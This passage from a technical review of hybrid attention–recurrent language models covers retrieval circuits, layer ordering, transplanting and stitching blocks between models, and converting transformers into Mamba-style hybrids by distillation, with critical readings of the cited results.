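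*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) separately supports the idea of a shared circuit. Its experiments gave models stories made up of facts such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", then asked where the ball was. The model first has to work out "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, and then look up her location. The experiments traced these two steps in twelve models by moving the stream at the last token from one story to another. In hybrids that alternate the two kinds of block, recurrent blocks carried "Alice" forward, and an attention block turned it into "garden".

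Kale and colleagues also found some retrieval without attention. The last few blocks of these hybrids are recurrent, with no attention after them. The researchers replaced the memories of these blocks with memories from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the answer towards "kitchen", multiplying its odds by 1.3 to 2.7. The shift depended on the person and not on the fact's position in the list, so these blocks were retrieving information.

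This need not contradict the complete failures that other researchers report. Normally, attention has already made "garden" much more likely than "kitchen", so multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 doesn't change the top answer. A test that counts only exact answers would record no retrieval. When Kale and colleagues also left out the last attention block's contribution at the final token, the memory swap increased the share of stories with the new location as the top answer by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in the weakest of the four.

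The results also depend on the choice of models. RecurrentGemma-9B was one of the three hybrids that showed no such effect. It updates each number of its state separately, so unlike Mamba-2, it has no direct way to store a value under a key. Two of Michalak and Abreu's three models were from this family. But two hybrids with Mamba-2 memories also showed no effect, so this difference in architecture does not fully explain the results.

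Almost all the detailed evidence comes from short artificial lists, which let researchers change one fact and keep everything else fixed. Retrieval from a long report may involve more steps and different blocks.

### Should recurrent blocks come before attention?

The circuit in Qwen3.5 runs from recurrent blocks to attention. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* describes tasks for which the opposite order is better. Its central theorem is that for any order of attention and recurrent layers, there is a task that a model with that order can solve within fixed limits on recurrent state size, vector precision and attention window length. A model of the same depth with a different order needs more of at least one of these to solve the same task.

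For example, suppose a text lists 1,000 values, then gives an index such as 412, followed by a long stretch of filler. At the end, the model has to output the 412th value. The attention window can reach the list from the index, but not from the end of the filler. Each value is one of 1,024 possibilities, so it takes 10 bits to store. If the attention layer comes first, it can find the value as soon as the index appears, and the recurrent layer has to carry only those 10 bits to the end. If the recurrent layer comes first, attention at the end can't reach the list, so the recurrent state has to hold all 1,000 values, or about 10,000 bits, until the index appears.

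The researchers trained small models on tasks of this type under a fixed memory budget, using sequences of about 150 tokens and a vocabulary of about 20. In one task, the model must recall the token a set distance before a separator and carry it to the end of the sequence. Among two-layer models, attention followed by Mamba reached perfect accuracy, and no other arrangement reached 50%. Of the 16 possible four-layer arrangements, the 11 with an attention layer somewhere before a Mamba layer solved the task in every training run. The other five reached between 12.5% and 87.1% accuracy in their best runs.

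The example depends on a limited attention window, because attention over the whole text could find value 412 from the end without a recurrent layer to carry it. A theorem in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a task that a hybrid model can solve with recurrent and attention layers in either order. The model follows a set of pointers through a series of swaps, then reports the value that one of them points to. Recurrent layers can work out the swaps before attention looks up the value, or attention can look up all the values before recurrent layers apply the swaps to them. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent model can solve this task for inputs of every length.

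Most current hybrids repeat a short pattern, so they contain both orders many times. In Qwen3.5-9B, attention block 3 comes after three recurrent blocks and before 21 others. The ordering theorem is therefore mainly a warning against putting all the blocks of one kind at one end of the stack, especially if attention has a short window. It doesn't predict the effect of swapping an attention block with a recurrent neighbour in a trained model, because the experiments used a separately trained model for each order.

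## Moving blocks between models and converting one kind into another

A block moved within one model still receives a residual stream much like the one it trained on, but a block moved into a separately trained model receives one with a different width, coordinates and scale. Researchers handle this mismatch by fitting a map between the two models, using models that descend from the same base model, or training the new combination until it works. Success is then harder to interpret, because the map or the training may account for part of what the block seems to do.

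### Why a foreign block fails

The simplest obstacle to moving a block between models is a difference in width. A block trained on a stream of 2,048 numbers has matrices sized for that width, so a stream of 2,560 numbers doesn't fit them and the program stops with an error.

Streams of equal width can still use different coordinates. Suppose a block in model A reads the first of two numbers and adds it to the second. Model B does the same computation, but its stream is A's stream rotated by a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a):

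```
Model A:  (3, 0)  →  (3, 3)
Model B:  (0, 3)  →  (−3, 3)
```

If a researcher inserts A's block into B unchanged, it reads the first number of (0, 3), which is zero, and adds nothing. With R as the rotation and f_A as the block's contribution, the repair is

```
x' = x + R f_A(R^{-1} x)
```

R^{-1} turns (0, 3) back into (3, 0), the block contributes (0, 3), and R turns that contribution into (−3, 0). Adding this to the original (0, 3) gives (−3, 3), the same as the output of B's own block.

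Two training runs have no reason to settle on the same coordinates. In a transformer with RMSNorm, a designer could rotate the embeddings, the output matrix and every block's matrices together without changing any prediction, because RMSNorm divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation leaves alone. (The normalization gains apply to fixed coordinates, so the designer would first have to merge them into the matrices that follow.)

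Differences in scale cause another problem. Normalization lets a transplanted block process input vectors of any length, but the block still adds its output to the new residual stream at its original scale. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) measured the average length of the input embedding vectors in six language models and found values from 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 in Gemma-2-2B. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a stream vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 80.7 by less than one degree.

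Kielian and colleagues tested these mismatches on embeddings rather than blocks. They kept Gemma-3-4B frozen and overwrote its input embeddings for 82,663 tokens with those of Qwen3-4B, which has the same width. Random guessing scores 50% on PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag.

| Input embeddings in Gemma-3-4B | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 78.7 | 57.5 |
| Qwen's, unchanged | 49.3 | 24.4 |
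| Qwen's, after the best-fitting rotation, rescaled to Gemma's average length | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen's, after a least-squares map, rescaled to Gemma's average length | 77.5 | 56.4 |

So real models differ by more than a rotation. A least-squares map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which accounted for nearly all of its advantage here. Surprisingly, the rotation failed even though it placed 97.6% of held-out tokens closest to their correct counterparts, almost the same share as the least-squares map, so vectors can be close enough to identify and still be unusable as input.

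A fitted map may also work only on the kind of input used to fit it. In another experiment, Kielian and colleagues trained an adapter that feeds speech to one language model, then tried to connect it to a second language model through a linear map. A map fitted on the adapter's outputs gave a word error rate of 3.2%, while maps fitted only on text or vocabulary embeddings failed in all 113 configurations.

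### Stitching two language models

To stitch two models, a researcher runs the lower blocks of one, passes the stream through a fitted map and continues in the upper blocks of the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of different sizes from the same family. The map multiplies the small model's stream by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b:

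```
h_large ≈ h_small P + b
```

They trained this map jointly with one in the opposite direction, minimizing the squared error in predicting the other model's stream, with a penalty if the two maps did not undo each other. They kept both models' weights fixed and did not train the maps on next-token prediction. The table gives the average loss per token on web text.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small below, large above | Large below, small above |
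|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the six stitched models does better than the small model alone, and the one that puts the 2B Gemma model's lower blocks under the 9B model's upper blocks has about twice the small model's perplexity. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, which is generous for some of them. Still, the upper blocks can clearly use most of what comes through the map, because a GPT-2 model that guessed evenly among its tokens would have a much higher loss, 10.8.

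Sending the stream from the small model to the large one and back raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence of shared features, because training penalized the maps for failing to undo each other, and the larger stream can hold everything in the smaller one.

The same maps can carry single directions from one model to the other. Chen and colleagues tried this with three kinds of tool:

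- **Features.** A sparse autoencoder rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands, which researchers try to interpret as features. An autoencoder moved from a small model to a large one did worse than one trained on the large model, partly because it can detect only directions that exist in the narrower stream. As a starting point for further training, it was useful. In the Pythia pair, it reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the stream's variance by 30 to 50%.
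- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the text from the stream. On average over eight datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70M were about as accurate on the mapped stream of Pythia-160M as probes trained on that model directly.
- **Steering vectors.** Vectors that make Gemma answer in another language also worked after transfer, but unevenly. Some languages kept nearly the full effect and others almost none, and languages that are more frequent in text tended to transfer better. Steering towards general formatting instructions transferred less well.

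In GPT-2, features tied to sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning usually transferred either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses much of its extra width for more specific meanings.

All the pairs share a tokenizer and training data, so their representations were likely to be similar anyway. The stitching results also apply only to the stream where the two models meet, and don't show that any particular block in one model does the same job as a block in the other.

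### Exchanging runs between Qwen and Granite

Zeng and colleagues exchanged Address runs between two model families that differ in developer, training and type of recurrence. An Address run is a series of recurrent blocks that determines which dictionary entry attention looks up. It has three Gated DeltaNet blocks in Qwen3.5-0.8B and nine Mamba-2 blocks in Granite-4.0-1B.

To connect the models without updating either one, they ran both on matching inputs and fitted linear maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. In one experiment, they repeated the output transplant with the donor prompt in one model and the host prompt in the other. The receiving model answered the question in the donor prompt in 83 to 99% of cases, compared with 92 to 100% for transplants within one model.

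In a more demanding experiment, they removed the receiver's run of blocks and inserted the donor's, which had to process the receiver's stream. Three controls tested whether something simpler would work. One left the gap empty, another filled it with a linear map applied to each token separately, and the third inserted the donor's blocks with their token mixers set to zero and their MLPs still running. The table gives retrieval accuracy.

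| Donor → receiver | Gap left empty | Linear map only | Donor without mixers | Complete donor run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite-4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite-4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the donor's recurrence carries the key from the question to the last token, since neither the MLPs nor a map applied to each token separately can do this. Picking one of the eight dictionary values at random would give an accuracy of 0.125, so the control scores of 0.14 to 0.30 may show little more than that the model still answers with a value from the dictionary.

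The result in the last row is much weaker. Qwen3.5-9B can recover from the loss of its Address run in later attention blocks, so Zeng and colleagues measured its accuracy right after attention block 19, where the intact model scores 0.75. The transplant from Granite-4.0-7B closed only about a quarter of the gap between 0.35, the score with the run removed, and 0.75. It put Granite's two Address runs back to back, without the attention block that normally separates them. Either run alone gave 0.34 to 0.36, no better than inserting nothing.

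The controls are essential because a fitted map can sometimes replace an entire run, as one did for the Encode run of Qwen3.5-9B. If Zeng and colleagues had transplanted a foreign Encode run between fitted maps, they could have learned nothing about the foreign blocks from a perfect score.

The task is also synthetic, with only 22 possible keys and 20 possible values. On this task, each family's run takes in the question's key and produces a vector that, after a linear map, guides the other model's attention. The two families' runs could still do this by different internal methods, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether a model with a foreign run still writes good ordinary text. Kielian and colleagues' failed speech maps are a reason not to assume that it does.

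### Transplants without a fitted map

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) copied blocks between separately trained models without any map. All the models use the 12-block GPT-2-small architecture and the same tokenizer, but one was trained on children's stories and the others on Python, C, assembly or machine code. Parra measured how well each model's activations predict brain responses recorded while people read sentences.

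Parra transplanted one block at a time, or only the embeddings, from the story model into each code model, and measured the effect at every later depth. Only 2 of 360 measurements differed significantly from the unedited receiver, and those two went in opposite directions. Parra points out that this result can't show that single blocks carry nothing, because the receiver's coordinates and normalization statistics differ from those the transplanted block was trained with.

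A transplant could also ruin a code model without lowering its score on this measure by much. On the main set of sentences, the code models averaged 0.069, hardly above the 0.064 of models with random weights.

Three of the code models scored only about 0.07 at block 9 when they received all 12 of the story model's transplanted blocks but kept their own embeddings, and the assembly model fell to −0.01. When the story model's embeddings were transplanted too, its first four blocks were enough to reach its own score of 0.114. Blocks trained on English stories need the embeddings they were trained with, even if width, architecture and tokenizer all match.

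Fine-tuned versions of one base model have less of this problem because they start from identical weights, and fine-tuning usually changes those weights too little to give the stream new coordinates. Layer swapping for cross-lingual transfer relies on this. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on a skill such as mathematics in English and another on the target language, then replace some of the first copy's blocks with the blocks at the same positions in the second, without needing a fitted map.

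In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied single weight matrices from attention and MLPs between Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. They ran both models in each pair on the same problems and chose the matrices whose average output size differed most. They then copied 8 to 128 of these matrices from the better model into the worse one and tested the result on 50 mathematics problems.

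In the most striking case, the weaker Phi model rose from three correct answers out of 50 (6%) to six (12%), although the donor got only four (8%). Yoon and colleagues call this a recovery of 300% and suggest that the two models' parts work together. The models could write only 32 tokens in this test, too few for most solutions, and the researchers picked the best of five transplant sizes using the same 50 problems.

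Some of the other gains are larger. With 128 tokens, a transplant raised one Phi model from 16% to 26%, compared with 30% for the donor. Phi-3-mini has 128 matrices of the kind Yoon and colleagues considered, four in each of its 32 blocks, and this transplant copied 64 of them. They interpret such results as evidence that mathematical ability is located in a small set of matrices, but replacing half of these matrices with those of a better sibling can be expected to make a model more like the sibling. A comparison with random sets of 64 would show whether their selection method contributes anything.

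### Turning attention into a recurrence

Conversion keeps most of a trained transformer and replaces its attention with recurrent mixers. Developers do this to get a recurrent model's memory savings for much less than it costs to train one from scratch.

In Mamba-2's recurrence, C, B and the input x correspond to attention's queries, keys and values. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang, Paliotta and colleagues used this correspondence to initialize the new mixers with attention's projection weights instead of random numbers. They converted large transformers with the GPU resources of an academic lab. A common version of their method replaces attention in steps, keeping it in half of the blocks, then a quarter, then an eighth. Together AI's blog post of the same name describes a further training step with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one complete answer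 over another.

The copied weights are only a rough starting point because the recurrence has no softmax. If a query has scores of 3 and 1 with two earlier tokens, softmax gives the tokens weights of 88% and 12%, whereas dividing each score by their sum gives 75% and 25%. Without further training, a converted model therefore spreads its attention too evenly.

Bick, Li and colleagues, in *Transformers to SSMs*, introduced a training procedure called MOHAWK that closes this gap in three stages. Each stage minimizes a different mismatch between the original model (the teacher) and the converted one (the student), where u is the teacher's stream at the block's input and M is the matrix of weights with which a mixer combines positions:

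```
1. Mixing:       ‖M_teacher(u) − M_student(u)‖
2. Block output: ‖Block_teacher(u) − Block_student(u)‖²
3. Whole model:  cross-entropy between the two next-token distributions
```

During the first two stages, each student block takes its input from the teacher's stream, so the blocks can train independently and in parallel. In the finished model, each block's input comes from other student blocks and includes their errors, so the third stage, end-to-end distillation, trains the blocks to work together.

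### From Pythia to Mamba without attention

Many converted models keep some attention. In the Apple study *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed all attention from Pythia-1B in two stages.

In the first stage, they approximated softmax attention with linear attention. A small learned network φ transforms queries and keys so that

```
φ(q) · φ(k) ≈ exp(q · k)
```

The first stage trained only φ, matching each block's output to the teacher's, and kept all other weights frozen. The second stage put the result into a Mamba-2 mixer, with φ(k) as B, φ(q) as C and every decay factor set to 1. Mamba's convolution and gate initially had no effect, so the new model started out behaving exactly like the linear-attention model. This stage then trained everything except the embeddings on ordinary next-token prediction.

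The two stages used 10 billion tokens, about 3% of what the teacher had trained on. Moudgil and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the tokens between the stages.

| Tokens for stage 1 / stage 2 | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 25.71 | 12.1 |
| 50% / 50% | 14.47 | 32.7 |
| 10% / 90% | 14.01 | 32.7 |
| 0% / 100% | 15.74 | 25.5 |
| Teacher (Pythia-1B) | 13.86 | 42.1 |

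Both stages help, but the second accounts for most of the improvement. Without the first stage, a model with the teacher's copied weights still reached a perplexity of 15.74. Distilling the transformer directly into a standard Mamba model never got perplexity below 100. So the transformer's weights are a very useful starting point for a recurrent model, but they need billions of tokens of training before they work as one.

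The perplexity of 14.01 probably makes the student look closer to its teacher than it is. Moudgil and colleagues trained the student on OpenWebText and measured perplexity on a held-out part of the same collection, but gave the teacher no extra training on it. The benchmarks, which don't favour the student in this way, show a larger gap. HellaSwag fell from 47.2 to 42.4 and LAMBADA from 42.1 to 32.7. In about 80% of LAMBADA passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text, so a model that can look back has an advantage.

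The student saves memory mainly on long texts. Its state takes 32 megabytes at any length, whereas the teacher's cache takes 128 megabytes at about 1,000 tokens and 2,048 megabytes at about 16,000. With the best batch size for each model on one GPU, the student generates text 8.5 times as fast as the teacher at about 16,000 tokens but only 0.66 times as fast at about 1,000.

### Keeping the heads that retrieve

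If retrieval is the main ability lost, a developer can keep attention only where retrieval depends on it. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* selects individual attention heads to keep, instead of whole blocks. The researchers switched off each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the highest-ranking heads, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and trained the student with the second and third stages of MOHAWK.

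The table gives the student's average score as a percentage of the original model's. The lookup task used to rank the heads is also one of the five retrieval tests, so the last column shows the average without it.

| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tests | Retrieval tests | Retrieval tests without the lookup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
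| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| 512 | 103.0 | 98.2 | 97.4 |

Keeping ten attention heads, or 2% of the total, recovers most of the retrieval performance, and keeping ten more adds little. None of these heads are necessary for the knowledge tests. The last row shows a student that kept all its attention and went through the same training, so about two points of the drop in retrieval scores come from the training rather than the conversion.

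Keeping whole attention blocks at regular intervals gives less predictable results. Students that kept 4 of the 16 blocks, or 128 heads in total, retained between 89.3% and 98.3% of the original retrieval average, depending on which four were kept. The 20 most important heads are spread over 11 blocks, so a few whole blocks cannot include them all.

With 20 attention heads, the recurrent heads could also be smaller. Reducing their state size from 64 to 8 lowered the retrieval average from 95.8% to 90.0% and left scores on the knowledge tests unchanged. The researchers call this a limited loss, though it is more than half as large as the gain from keeping 10 heads instead of 5. They tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger models might spread retrieval over more heads.

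### Priming

Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, a study from Amazon, converted much larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and kept attention in half of the blocks of its main models. To decide which half, they started from a theorem about how large a recurrent state has to be to reproduce a given attention pattern. If M is the matrix of attention weights for a text of T tokens, the smallest possible state size is

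```
n = max over k of rank( M[rows k+1 to T, columns 1 to k] )
```

The selected part of M contains the weights that later tokens give to the first k tokens. If all later tokens use the same weighted average of those k tokens, its rank is 1 and one stored value per channel is enough. If each later token attends to a different earlier token, the rank can be as large as the number of tokens, and a small state must lose information.

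Computing this rank for every block and text is impractical, so they instead limited one attention block at a time to the latest 2,048 tokens, which also limits the rank, and measured how much the model's scores fell on long-context tasks. They made a block recurrent if limiting it lowered the scores little. The remaining attention blocks were mostly in the middle and later parts of the stack, irregularly spaced. Choosing blocks this way gave scores on long texts about 30% higher than spacing the attention blocks evenly.

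As in earlier conversions, the new mixers start from attention's query, key, value and output matrices, learn to match the original model's outputs on web text, and finally train together with the rest of the model. Groups of query heads in Qwen3 share keys and values. This does little harm in attention, which stores every token, but it makes the recurrent states within a group nearly alike and wastes memory. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a small learned projection that lets the heads store different information.

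The whole process for the 8B model took fewer than 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen3. That figure covers only the conversion, since the method starts from a fully trained transformer.

The best 32B hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than the original Qwen3-32B on reasoning benchmarks. The hybrid scored within about 1% of a transformer that received the same additional training, so the architecture doesn't explain this gain. More importantly, the hybrid needed roughly half the cache memory and generated text up to 2.3 times as fast at a length of 128,000 tokens.

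### Converted models that bypass their new mixers

A converted model can score well without using its new linear component, and Benfeghoul and colleagues found that some converted models do bypass it. The risk is greatest in designs that add a sliding window of ordinary attention to each linear mixer, because the window already gives good predictions on short texts and leaves little for the linear mixer to learn during training. For these designs, benchmarks with short questions can't distinguish a successful conversion from a transformer that has lost its long-range attention.

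Priming includes a comparison that helps to rule this out for its own models. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a hybrid with sliding-window attention in place of the recurrent mixers. On long-context tests, all the hybrids with recurrent mixers scored at least 5.5% higher than this one, although the sliding windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent states. Recurrent mixers that contributed nothing beyond the most recent tokens should not have had this advantage. A more direct test would be to switch off the recurrent mixers in the finished model, as Borobia and colleagues did in hybrids trained from scratch, and measure how much its performance drops on long texts.
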